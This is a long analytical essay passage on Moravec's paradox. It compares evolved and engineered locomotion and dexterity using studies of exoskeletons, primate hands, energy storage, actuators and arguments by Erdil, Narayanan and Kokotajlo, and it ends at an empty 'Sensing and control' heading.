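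In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, Mayr (1983) defended trying adaptive explanations first. He argued that nobody can directly prove that a trait arose by chance, so biologists should turn to chance only after the other explanations have failed. In *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, Queller (1995) conceded that biologists in the 1970s had sometimes proposed adaptive hypotheses without much evidence. But he held that such hypotheses can be tested, that testing takes time, and that many had since held up. He also cited a finding that many papers citing Gould and Lewontin consider the alternatives to adaptation that the two proposed, but reject them in favour of an adaptive explanation in the case at hand.

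Part of the disagreement is about two different claims. *Adaptationism* (2024), a chapter in a book on the philosophy of evolutionary theory, separates a thesis about what natural selection has done from a rule for doing research. Maynard Smith and Mayr mainly defended the rule. The argument that robots will lag depends on the thesis being true of movement in particular. A successful model of step length supports the thesis for step length, given the legs people have, but doesn't show that those legs are the best possible.

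### When people can improve on an evolved trait

Bostrom and Sandberg address the same issue as a practical question about enhancing humans with drugs, surgery or genetic changes. They recommend asking of any proposed enhancement why humans have not already evolved that way. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

There are three possible reasons why humans lack a trait that seems useful. The first is that conditions have changed. Human bodies evolved where food was often scarce, so a trait that burned more calories could be harmful then and welcome now. The second is that people want something different from what selection rewards. Contraception, for example, lowers fitness, yet many people value it. The third is that evolution was unable to produce the trait, because the materials available to it were unsuitable,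 because it was stuck at a local optimum, or because there had not been enough generations.

Sickle-cell disease is an example of the third kind. One copy of the sickle-cell gene gives some protection against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. In a malarial region it would be best for everyone to have exactly one copy, but each child of two such people has a 25 per cent chance of inheriting two. Selection cannot remove this risk, whereas a factory avoids the problem because it can build every machine to the same specification.

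All three answers apply to robots at least as well as to people. A robot can run on mains electricity, its owner may want only an arm that repeats one movement accurately for years, and it can be made of steel. These are good reasons to expect machines to beat bodies at particular tasks, but weaker reasons to expect engineers to match a whole body. As Bostrom and Sandberg point out, fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads is much easier than designing and building the car. They also warn that evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers cannot yet do with the best technology.

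### A test on human walking

Walking is a good place to look for an optimum, since people do so much of it and nearly any change to their gait makes it more tiring. Collins, Wiggin and Sawicki (2015), in *Reducing the energy cost of human walking using an unpowered exoskeleton*, tried to improve it without adding any energy. In theory, walking on level ground at a steady speed needs no energy input, because on average the body neither speeds up nor rises. Much of the energy people use goes to muscles that produce force while hardly changing length, as when someone holds a heavy bag still, and a mechanical clutch can hold a force without using any energy.

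The device is a light frame hinged at the ankle, with a spring that runs alongside the calf muscles and the Achilles tendon. When the heel lands, a ratchet engages the spring. The spring stretches as the body moves forward over the foot, then recoils towards the end of the step. The ratchet then releases the spring so the foot can swing freely. The device has no motor, battery or computer, and weighs between 408 and 503 grams per leg depending on the wearer's size.

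Nine healthy people walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres a second, with and without the device and with springs of different stiffness. With the best spring, the energy they used for walking fell from 2.88 to 2.67 watts per kilogram of body weight, a saving of 7.2 per cent, or about 15 watts for a 70-kilogram person. Collins and colleagues compare this to taking off a 4-kilogram backpack. These figures exclude the energy people use just to stand. Including it reduces the saving to about 5 per cent. The 7.2 per cent estimate is imprecise because only nine people took part. Its standard error of 2.6 percentage points implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13 per cent.

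Electrical activity in the soleus, one of the main calf muscles, fell by 22 per cent in the middle of the step, which fits the idea behind the design. Very stiff springs removed the benefit, apparently because the wearers' muscles began to work against the springs or to contract at inefficient speeds. Later devices support the general result. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the metabolic energy of walking and running*, applied the unpowered approach to the hip, in both walking and running. In *A lightweight passive ankle exoskeleton with dual-phase energy harvesting and stiffness adaptation*, a second spring replaced the clutch, and energy use still fell.

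So human walking uses more energy than it has to, at least on a level treadmill. Collins and colleagues think that passive, clutch-like structures could exist in nature, in which case selection failed to produce an improvement that biological materials allowed. But energy use on a treadmill is only part of fitness. The same calf also has to sprint, climb and stand on tiptoe, and the experiment did not test whether a permanent clutch would interfere with those movements. The engineers also relied on the human design, adding a half-kilogram device to each leg of a person who still did all the balancing. Even this improvement was hard to achieve. Inventors had been designing such walking aids since at least 1890, but the first machine to reduce the energy people use in normal walking came in 2013, and it used external power.

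### Comparing the two searches

Engineers can plan ahead, so they can build mechanisms whose parts are useless alone. They may also learn what to fix from a single failed test. Animals have to survive to pass on their genes, and Burden and colleagues observe that this limits how far each generation can experiment.

Engineers can also use improvements made for other products, such as a better battery designed for telephones, whereas a mutation that helps a cockroach run does nothing for a cheetah. Robots can also share what they learn. If a thousand identical machines each practise for eight hours, they collect 8,000 hours of experience in a day, and the policy trained on it (the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next) can be copied to all of them. No animal can copy its reflexes to others this way. The benefit shrinks when the robots differ, since a policy trained with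 one kind of gripper may work badly with another.

Borrowing also has a drawback. Burden and colleagues point out that industry developed most of the parts in running robots for efficient mass production, and few are what a designer would choose for running. Engineering is therefore somewhat path-dependent too, though a laboratory with enough money can avoid this by having a new part made.

Evolution has had better test conditions than engineering. It tests whole organisms in the real world, among mud, disease and predators, so a weakness that matters eventually affects how many offspring they leave. Engineers run many of their trials in simulation, where a fall damages no hardware, but a control policy can exploit an error in the simulated physics and then fail on a real floor.

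Evolved designs have also been through far more trials than engineered ones. Burden and colleagues estimate that there have been between 1,000 and 10 million times as many generations of animals as of robots. If running robots have been through 50 generations of design, for example, animals would have been through between 50,000 and 500 million. Burden and colleagues also estimate that there have been 1,000 times as many humans as robots of all kinds, and perhaps a quintillion (10^18) times as many insects.

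Such figures don't measure how hard running is, because the number of attempts a search needs depends heavily on what each attempt reveals. Someone opening a lock with 20 dials of ten digits each may need 10^20 attempts if they learn only whether the lock has opened, but at most 200 if they hear a click whenever a dial reaches the right digit. Natural selection works with a weak signal, because an animal's number of offspring depends on much besides how well it runs. An engineer whose robot falls over can read the record of every joint and see which one slipped.

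Engineers cannot always tell when they have one part of a design right. The best stiffness for an ankle depends on the foot, the weight above it and the policy that controls it, so changing one of these can change the best setting for the others. Burden and colleagues warn that there are too many combinations of body and policy to explore by brute force. They add that researchers have only a few narrow ways to measure agility or robustness, so engineers lack a good score for some of the qualities they most want to improve.

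The counts also include many trials that had little to do with the skill being compared. Insect evolution contributed nothing to the human foot, and in any lineage many generations passed with little change in how the animals moved. Burden and colleagues themselves remark that robots have improved much faster than animals did. In 2024 they judged that animals still outperformed robots in range, agility and robustness, but were optimistic that legged robots would one day outrun animals. By late 2026 robots had overtaken people in running but not in handwork, although the ratio of generations can hardly have changed since 2024.

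## Whether the age or complexity of a skill predicts how hard it is to build

How long a skill has been under selection cannot be the only factor in how hard it is to engineer. If it were, machines would have acquired human skills in order from youngest to oldest. But animals have signalled to each other for hundreds of millions of years, and two computers already exchange information far faster than two people can. Erdil gives this example in his 2024 essay to show that Moravec's evolutionary explanation, which he broadly accepts, is incomplete.

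### Erdil's version of the argument

In Erdil's version, a skill is hard for machines if it is old and if getting better at it strongly raised fitness. Communication is old, but for most of its history an animal that was good at it gained little, because others of its species communicated poorly. General reasoning mattered to early humans but is too recent for selection to have refined it much. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Erdil adds that machines can make up for worse algorithms if they can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime.

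Nobody can measure how strongly selection acted on most human skills in the past, so Erdil proposes a proxy, which is the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training. Long, heavy selection should leave people nearly equal at a skill, so the bigger the gap, the sooner he expects machines to do the task. He would not expect genes to make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but he thinks they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. He thinks this also explains why Moravec's paradox surprises people. They judge a task's difficulty by how far ahead the best performers are, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling muscles, which Erdil thinks is the reverse of the true order.

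He expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering, much of the work of senior managers, and art that needs no physical skill, such as novels and music. He expected it to take over the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. He did not think working in person was enough to protect a job, since teachers and pharmacists usually work in person but need little dexterity.

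Erdil concedes that the ranking fails if selection found the best designs early. He doubts that it did because AI systems perform poorly at some of the old skills, and he calls this evidence less than decisive. The evidence is weaker than that, because the theory is supposed to explain this same poor performance.

### Do small differences between people show heavy selection?

Genetics gives the proxy some support. Selection should quickly spread the best variants of any gene that affects fitness, leaving little heritable variation in the traits most closely tied to fitness. *The Origin of Additive Genetic Variance Driven by Positive Selection* cites a study of wild female red deer that fits this prediction. The heritability of lifespan and total number of offspring was zero, while leg and jaw length were much more heritable.

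Heritability, however, is a share of the total variation, so it can be low even when genes add a lot of variation, if luck and surroundings add much more. According to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, traits tied to fitness typically have low heritability but more genetic variation relative to their average than traits of body shape do. Suppose the number of offspring has a standard deviation of 50 per cent of its mean and a heritability of 0.1, while leg length has a standard deviation of 4 per cent of its mean and a heritability of 0.5. The genetic part of the standard deviation is the total multiplied by the square root of heritability, or 16 per cent of the mean for offspring and 3 per cent for legs. This is the measure that matters for Erdil's proxy, because "ten times as productive" is also a comparison relative to an average, and the pattern it shows counts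 against his argument.

The size of a gap also depends on the task. Nobody runs ten times as fast as the median adult, because legs and lungs limit speed, but nothing similar limits how many theorems a person can prove. People would therefore differ little in running speed even if selection had hardly acted on it. Reading is also a problem for the proxy, because most well-schooled adults read at speeds within about a factor of two of each other, even though writing is only a little over 5,000 years old.

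### The tasks that nobody counts

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. A test would rate many tasks by how hard they are for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. He thinks AI researchers are interested in only two of the plot's four quadrants: tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as playing football, and tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines, such as searching the web. They say little about tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts.

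This selection could create the paradox even if difficulty for people and difficulty for machines were unrelated. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each quadrant. Knowing that a task is easy for people then doesn't help predict whether it is easy for machines. But if the 200 uninteresting tasks are removed, every remaining task that people find easy is hard for machines, and vice versa.

Tasks that are hard for both people and machines are not much of a problem for Erdil's version, which is about matching people. People predict stock prices badly, so a machine can match them without being good at it. Tasks that are easy for both are more of a problem, such as Narayanan's example of measuring how bright an image is. Sensing light is among the oldest animal abilities and must often have mattered for survival, but a cheap light meter can do it. A defender of the theory could answer that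 the task is so simple that selection had little left to improve early on. That may be true, but then someone has to know how simple a task is before using its age to predict how hard it is to build.

Narayanan also points to computer vision, which people once cited as a case of the paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, AI became much better at recognising objects, thanks to deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and graphics chips fast enough to run it. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*. Good machine vision arrived decades after programs that could do calculus, so the age of a skill may have been a fair guide to the order in which machines acquired it. But nobody could have used age to predict when machine vision would improve, and the claim that robots will lag for a long time is about timing.

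### Mathematics as a test of the ranking

Narayanan also objects that reasoning may not be a separate, recent skill. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed settings with complete rules, such as stacking blocks, but failed in open ones, where reasoning needs common sense. He suggests that nobody may be able to learn abstract reasoning without the abilities that animal brains acquired over hundreds of millions of years. He wrote that AI was still far from replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research, and he regards superhuman AI reasoning as a myth.

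Ten months later, AI passed a very hard test of reasoning. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an article in Understanding AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

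The proof counts heavily against Narayanan's scepticism, at least for mathematics, and supports Erdil's ranking. In December 2024 Erdil ranked mathematics among the first skills AI would take over and jobs needing dexterity among the last. Less than two years later, AI had helped to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while robots were still slow and unreliable at ordinary manual tasks.

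AI's early mastery of mathematics doesn't show that Erdil's reason for the ranking is right. Narayanan suggests that AI may become good at chess because a program can play millions of games and find out at once which ones it won, whereas nothing can instantly mark millions of legal arguments. Proof checkers give AI the same advantage in mathematics. Since mathematics is both a recent skill and easy to check, AI's early success at it fits both explanations. Management and novel-writing would be a better test, because both are recent but hard to score. If AI masters them about as soon as it mastered mathematics, that would favour Erdil's account.

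*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) extended the ranking to the whole US labour market. Three language models scored about 19,000 work tasks on how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. Management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. This matches Erdil's order, but the models were applying his theory, and Schaal concedes that the examples in their instructions may have influenced the scores. The index also doesn't test the theory's predictions against the jobs that machines have taken over.

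### Birds, aeroplanes and complexity

People who expect a long lag often cite the complexity of bodies and brains as well as their age. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that this complexity is almost no evidence of difficulty, because evolution produces complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes. If a plain neural network ten times the size of a human brain were enough for human-level AI, the brain would still be as complicated as it is. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and could hardly pass through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give a child many more chances to die before reproducing. Selection would therefore favour instincts and specialised circuits that save on neurons and experience, but an engineer with a warehouse full of computers has much less need for such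 shortcuts.

The argument is that a complicated brain is nearly as likely if the task is easy as if it is hard. Suppose someone thinks the task is equally likely to be easy or hard, and would expect to find a complicated brain 99 per cent of the time if it is hard and 95 per cent if it is easy. Finding one should raise their estimate that the task is hard only from 50 to 51 per cent.

Kokotajlo was writing about brains, but his main example is bird flight. A sceptic in the late nineteenth century could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, such as how they soar for long distances without flapping and how they stay stable in the air. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected power-to-weight ratios for early engines. Powered flight arrived at about the time these ratios reached that of bird muscle. Aeroplanes did not need to flap or take off from rough ground, and they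 used far more energy than birds. He argues that with still stronger engines, inventors would have needed even less insight, because a crude machine with a few rotors would have flown. He regards flight as only weak evidence about AI and would like a study of other inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

Kokotajlo thinks a sound argument from biology has to show that a machine needs the feature in question and that engineers won't soon find a way to provide it. This is hard to show for running, because a robot can make up for a wasteful stride with stronger motors and a larger battery, much as aeroplanes did with engines. Extra power is of little use to a hand, since a gripper ten times as strong still has to fit through the handle of a mug and pick up an egg without breaking it. But engineers can improve the control of a hand with more computing and more practice, so Kokotajlo's argument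 is stronger for the control than for the hand itself.

An aeroplane also has to do less than a household robot. Aeroplanes are useful because they carry heavy loads quickly over long distances better than birds can, even though they cannot perch on a twig. A robot that did all of a person's housework would need something closer to the full range of human physical skills.

### Running is older than gripping

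Running and gripping are both physical skills, so they test the age explanation more fairly than chess and walking do. The basic circuits for walking are probably at least as old as the last common ancestor of skates and land vertebrates, which lived about 420 million years ago. Jung, Baek and colleagues (2018), in *The Ancient Origins of Neural Substrates for Land Walking*, studied the little skate, a flat fish that moves its left and right pelvic fins alternately, much as a land animal moves its legs. It connects nerves to its fin muscles using a genetic programme that land animals also use for their limbs. Faster gaits have evolved repeatedly. *Divergent evolution of terrestrial locomotor abilities in extant Crocodylia* lists toads, turtles and mammals among the groups in which galloping or bounding arose.

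The human precision grip, which holds a small object between the pads of the thumb and a finger, is far younger. Karakostis, Haeufle and colleagues (2021), in *Biomechanics of the human thumb and the evolution of dexterity*, modelled the muscle that draws the thumb across the palm and calculated how much turning force it would produce in fossil hands. Nobody knows how strong the muscle was in extinct species, so they ran the model with both human and chimpanzee strength. Even with human muscle strength, *Australopithecus*, a group of early human relatives, produced less turning force than modern humans. Two thumb bones from Swartkrans in South Africa gave higher results than *Australopithecus*, which puts the appearance of an efficient thumb at about 2 million years ago.

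Other fossils suggest an earlier date. In *Early Origin for Human-Like Precision Grasping*, Almécija, Moyà-Solà and Alba (2010) examined a bone from the tip of a thumb of *Orrorin*, an early upright walker that lived about 6 million years ago. The bone already had the main features that go with a pad-to-pad grip in living people. They infer that hands became skilled at handling natural objects once they were no longer needed for moving around, long before anyone made stone tools. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns the shape of the thumb's tip and the other the force at its base.

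The fossils are hard to interpret, however. *Impacted Bones*, a 2026 review, describes contradictory studies of early hands, including one which suggests that *Australopithecus sediba* used its hands much as members of our own genus did. *Phalangeal cortical bone distribution reveals different dexterous and climbing behaviors* found instead that the finger bones of this species resemble those of great apes and mainly bore the loads of locomotion. But even if the human grip is 6 million years old, the oldest date proposed, the circuits for walking are 70 times older. If older skills were harder to build, robots should have mastered the grip long before they could run, but they learned to run first.

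Part of that gap comes from comparing a general ability with a specifically human one. People are unusual in running long distances on two legs, and *Endurance running and the evolution of Homo* dates this ability to about 2 million years ago from traces in fossil skeletons, which makes it about as old as the efficient thumb. If human running and human gripping are equally old, age gives no reason to expect one to be harder to build into a robot than the other.

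### Does the grip inherit an older history?

A defender of the age explanation can reply, with good evidence, that the grip is a recent use of much older anatomy. *Ancient somatosensory circuit architectures employ flexible molecular strategies* (Lee, Frazel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the little skate shares the basic layout of its touch circuits with mammals, so touch may be as old as walking.

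Primates also control their hands partly through old neural pathways. *Primate dexterous hand movements are controlled by functionally distinct premotoneuronal systems* (Takei, Oya and Seki, 2026) reports recordings from neurons in macaques as the monkeys gripped a small object between finger and thumb. One route from the brain to the hand muscles passes through relay neurons in the spinal cord and is common among mammals. A newer route, which evolved in primates, runs directly from the brain's motor cortex to the neurons that drive the muscles. A typical relay neuron affected more muscles than a neuron of the newer route and contributed about four times as much to the activity of each. Takei and colleagues conclude that the old route produces the broad pattern of the grip and the new one adjusts individual muscles. They identified only 14 relay neurons and 19 neurons of the newer route.

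Fine control of the fingers lies between these extremes in age. Galagos are small primates whose brains probably resemble those of the earliest primates. When researchers stimulated galagos' brains electrically, few sites moved the digits alone, according to *Movement representations in motor, somatosensory, and posterior parietal cortex*. Early primates therefore probably closed all their digits together. Macaques can learn to perform a precision grip with almost no failures, whereas trained rats and mice, which lack the direct route, often succeed only 50 to 60 per cent of the time at picking up a food pellet, though with a different kind of grasp (*Recent advances in our understanding of the primate corticospinal system*).

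Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, found that across 95 living and extinct primate species, those with longer thumbs relative to their fingers tend to have larger brains. Humans and most of their extinct relatives have exceptionally long thumbs, but these are about as long as the pattern predicts for primates with such large brains. Dexterity therefore evolved across the primates as a whole, and it seems to need a lot of brain tissue. However, the link is only a correlation, and large brains are useful for much besides controlling hands.

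This makes the history of grip longer, but not longer than that of running. The little skate has the basic circuits for both touch and walking, and fine finger control came much later. At best the two skills are equally old, which doesn't explain why robots mastered one first. And if a skill is as old as the oldest abilities it depends on, then mathematics is ancient too, because a mathematician's brain is built on the same foundations, as Moravec accepted. Dating skills this way therefore removes the difference in age that his explanation relied on.

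Erdil's caveat suggests another explanation. Selection may have quickly found good ways to run, so that the remaining hundreds of millions of years added little. This is plausible because galloping evolved repeatedly. If so, the number of times a skill evolved may be a better guide to its difficulty than its age, though nobody has tested that either.

### Contact, data and feedback

The physics of contact is one explanation for the gap between running and handwork that doesn't involve evolution. A fingertip on an object can stick, slide or come away, so five fingertips have 243 (3^5) possible combinations, and the object moves differently in each. A runner on a dry track mostly needs only three: left foot down, right foot down, or both in the air.

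Small changes at a contact can also have large effects. To hold a glass between two fingertips, each fingertip must press with a force of at least W/(2μ), where W is the weight of the glass and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the surfaces grip. A 300-gram glass weighs 2.9 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, each fingertip must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If water halves μ, the force needed doubles to 5.9 newtons, and a robot that doesn't detect the change and keeps pressing with 2.9 newtons will drop the glass.

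Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) offers another possible explanation, attributing the paradox largely to scarce data. The company, which develops AI models for controlling robots, points out that nobody posts instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan. It trained robots on household tasks such as spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them. A model with earlier training on robot data completed 72 per cent of the steps on average, though it finished the tasks only about half the time. A model without that training completed 9 per cent of the steps and finished no tasks. The earlier data clearly made a large difference, although this is the company's own comparison. Even so, the company had to leave out two of the tasks because the robot's gripper was too wide to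 fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

Skills also differ in how much feedback a robot gets while learning them. A robot learning to run can be scored continuously on its speed and whether it is still upright. One learning to use a key may get no useful signal until the lock turns, and then somebody has to put the key back on the table for the next attempt. A simulator can reset the key automatically, but it has to reproduce correctly how the key sticks and slides. To simulate running on flat ground, it needs to model little more than the robot's body and the contact between its feet and a hard surface.

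The order in which machines acquired mathematics, running and handwork fits differences in data and feedback better than it fits the age of the skills. Mathematics has a vast written record and an automatic checker, running has simulators and a simple score, and handwork has little data or feedback. Contact physics is irrelevant to mathematics, but it helps to explain why data on handwork is scarce, because a simulator that gets friction wrong produces misleading practice data. Evolution could still matter indirectly, if people handle contact so well because selection refined their skin and reflexes.

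The explanations imply different lags. If the main problem is a lack of data, then once there are enough recordings of handwork, robots could improve at it as abruptly as computers did at recognising objects. If robots need better hands first, more recordings will help much less.

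## Animal and engineered parts compared by measurement

If robots need better bodies, researchers should be able to measure which parts fall short. Muscles, bones and nerves do much the same jobs as motors, struts and cables, so their performance can be compared. Two such comparisons seem to conflict. An informal working document estimates that human artefacts are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their biological counterparts. In 2024 Burden and colleagues found that engineered parts mostly equal or outperform animal parts, even though the animals ran better.

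### A rough table of artefacts and organs

The working document is unsigned and undated, though it links to a news article from August 2018. People often credit it to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The evidence comes from *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post about an AI forecast by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy. The post mentions a comparison of evolved and designed systems that Cotra drew on when she assumed that an AI would need ten times as much computation as a brain. An archive of the blog includes the caption "Source: This document by Paul Christiano" on its index page *Paul Christiano*, but the caption's link is missing, so the attribution is only probable.

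The document compares evolved and engineered solutions to the same problems by how much energy or mass each needs for a given level of performance. The results are given in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

| Artefact | Measure | Compared with biology, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 1 to 2 worse |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 1 better |
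| Solar panel | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 2 worse |
| V100 computer chip | Calculations per watt | 1 to 2 worse |
| V100 computer chip | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 worse |
| Light sensor | Performance for the power used | 3 to 4 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 2 worse |

The dialysis row shows how rough these figures are. A machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about 10 hours a week, which averages about 150 watts. The figure for the kidneys is a guess that assumes they use energy in proportion to their weight. At 0.5 per cent of a body that runs on 80 watts, they would use 0.4 watts, nearly 400 times less than the machine. But physiologists generally put the kidneys' share of the body's resting energy at 7 or 8 per cent, or about 6 watts, which cuts the ratio to 25. A normal course of dialysis,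 however, does only a fraction of the filtering that healthy kidneys do, so for equal work the ratio is probably above 100.

To compare manufacturing costs, the author converts money into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and counts an organ's cost as roughly the calories in its tissue. A $15,000 dialysis machine serves about 15 people, so each person's share is $1,000, or 20,000 kilowatt-hours. A kidney contains about 0.2 kilowatt-hours. The ratio is 100,000, which the author lowers to nearer 10,000 because the machine's price includes patents and licences. Across the whole document, engineered parts are 100 to 10,000 times worse on manufacturing cost, on top of the gap in efficiency. Some rows in the table also differ from the author's own working. For energy storage, the working gives a gap of more than 1,000, but the table has 100.

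The document's estimates are 50 trillion calculations a second on 300 watts for Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2017, and 1,000 trillion on 20 watts for the brain. The brain therefore does 300 times as many calculations per watt. The document's final ratio is lower, at about 30, partly because the chip works at higher precision than a brain seems to need. Nvidia rates its B200, announced in 2024, at about 2,250 trillion calculations a second on about 1,000 watts. The document's V100 figure was 40 per cent of that chip's rated peak, and the same percentage for the B200 gives 900 trillion. This reduces the unadjusted ratio from 300 to about 55, and to below 30 at the lower precision.

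The brain's computing speed is much less certain than the chip's. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate of between 10^13 and 10^17 calculations a second. At the bottom of that range, the B200 is already more efficient than the brain, and at the top, the brain is more than 5,000 times as efficient as the B200. The gap in manufacturing energy is wider and favours the brain. Even if a B200 cost only the $3,000 that the author assumed for a V100, making it would represent 60,000 kilowatt-hours, against about 2 for a brain.

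For robots, the most important row is locomotion, but the document shows no working for it. Its section on actuators, the parts that produce force or motion, is an unfinished list of things to look up. One entry compares a UR5, a common industrial arm that weighs 20 kilograms and lifts 5, with a human arm that weighs 4 and lifts 20. The human arm therefore lifts 20 times as much relative to its weight, but a person lifting 20 kilograms also uses their back and legs, and the UR5 can go on lifting all day. The author comments on the entry that "There are better metrics".

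### Evolved and engineered flight

*Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set out a more careful version of the same idea. It listed 32 problems, from swimming to storing energy. For each one, the group planned to find out how long engineers took to get from half to twice evolution's best performance. That would be very useful evidence on how long robots are likely to lag, but the 2019 page had no results yet.

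AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines. *flights of wonder*, a blog post about the study, summarised the result as "Evolution mostly won". The wandering albatross was 2 to 8 times as efficient as the best machine, a Boeing 747, measured by mass times distance per unit of energy.

AI Impacts (2020) reversed the result in October 2022 by adding the Airbus Zephyr S, an uncrewed solar aircraft, which scored 112 kilogram-metres per joule against the albatross's 1.4 to 3.0. This score can't measure flying efficiency alone. In level flight an aircraft must use at least enough energy to overcome drag, so its score times the strength of gravity (9.8) cannot exceed its ratio of lift to drag. For the Zephyr that product is about 1,100, while the best gliders have a ratio of around 70. The Zephyr's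 score is so high because AI Impacts did not count sunlight as energy used. It also did not count the wind that carries the albatross.

The choice of measure can reverse the result of a comparison. On the same energy, a monarch butterfly flies more than 100 million times as far as a 747. But the butterfly weighs only half a gram, and when distance is multiplied by the mass moved, the 747 does about three times better.

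### Energy storage and the cost of transport

Burden and colleagues divided animals and robots into five systems: power, frame, actuation, sensing and control. They compared most parts by weight, because a runner has to carry them. *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024) contains the calculations.

Animals have their clearest lead in energy storage. Pure fat holds 39.5 megajoules per kilogram. Fat tissue is 87 per cent fat, and cells turn about 70 per cent of its energy into ATP, the chemical that drives muscle, so a kilogram of tissue supplies 24 megajoules, or 6.7 kilowatt-hours. The batteries of four walking robots averaged 0.19 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. The main article gives the difference as about 50-fold, but the supplement's figures make it 35-fold. Electric motors can turn more than 90 per cent of the energy they receive into work, whereas muscle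 fibres usually convert about 30 per cent, which reduces fat's lead to about 12-fold when measured by the work produced.

Batteries can deliver 10.9 kilowatts per kilogram, compared with 1.2 for mitochondria, the parts of a cell that make ATP. But they recharge at only about 0.2 kilowatts per kilogram, while the human gut takes in energy at about 0.8. Refuelling from a petrol pump is tens of thousands of times faster than either, and a robot can also swap its battery.

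How far a runner gets also depends on its cost of transport, the energy needed to move a unit of body weight over a unit of distance:

cost of transport = energy / (weight × distance)

Ranger, a robot that Cornell engineers designed to set distance records, walked 65 kilometres on one charge in 31 hours, averaging about 2 kilometres an hour. Burden and colleagues put its cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance, at half a person's. A rough check of the record walk gives a higher ratio, about three-quarters. Ranger weighed 9.9 kilograms, including an estimated 2.3 kilograms of batteries. If those held 0.19 kilowatt-hours per kilogram and the walk emptied them, Ranger used 1.6 megajoules. Its weight times the distance was 6.3 million newton-metres, so its cost of transport was about 0.25. The exoskeleton experiment by Collins and colleagues implies about 0.34 for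 people, including the energy they would use just standing. By either estimate, Ranger used less energy than a person of the same weight would have, which is hard to reconcile with a table that rates machine locomotion 100 times worse.

Ranger achieved this by giving up almost every other ability useful for walking. It needed a smooth track, and a small stone could have made it fall. A person who had walked as far would still have most of their fat left.

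### Frames and muscles

For its density, carbon fibre is about seven times as stiff as bone and six times as strong. Tendon stores more elastic energy per kilogram than carbon fibre (5,800 joules against 3,750), but Kevlar stores 14,700 and natural rubber 367,000. Such springy materials are too soft to hold a body up, so a good leg combines them with something rigid, as an animal's leg does. These figures don't cover stopping cracks or healing, both of which bone does well.

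With muscles and motors, the winner depends on how much of the machine one weighs. Torque is turning force, and power is torque times speed of rotation. The supplement gives these values per kilogram:

| Actuator | Peak torque (newton-metres) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Human muscle | 100 to 133 | 117 |
| Electric motor alone | 14 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| German Aerospace Center joint, with gears and spring | 48 | 426 |
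| University of Texas actuator, with screw and spring | 72 | 94 |
| MIT powered ankle, with screw and spring | 164 | 329 |

The human torque figures are for the elbow and ankle, and the power figure is for the knee. A bare motor is far more powerful than muscle but produces little torque, because it works best spinning much faster than a leg swings. Gears trade speed for torque but add weight and waste energy, so the tenfold power advantage that Burden and colleagues report for motors mostly disappears in complete units. The MIT ankle still exceeds human muscle in both torque and power per kilogram, although its weight figure excludes the ankle's structure. Muscle varies a lot too. The largest thigh muscles of a greyhound produce only 6 to 10 newton-metres per kilogram, apparently because they evolved for speed.

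Gears cause another problem when the foot lands. A gearbox that multiplies a motor's torque by n multiplies the motor's resistance to sudden changes of speed by n². That is a factor of 34 for the 5.8:1 gearbox in MIT's Cheetah robot, but 10,000 for a 100:1 gearbox, and the joint then hardly gives when the ground pushes back. A running robot's feet can hit the ground with a force of three times its body weight. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, describe how designers avoided this problem with wide, flat motors, now common in four-legged and humanoid robots, that produce enough torque to need only low gear ratios. Artificial muscles might eventually be lighter and softer, but Frey and colleagues judge that problems with manufacturing, durability and control still keep them out of commercial machines.

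### Sensing and control

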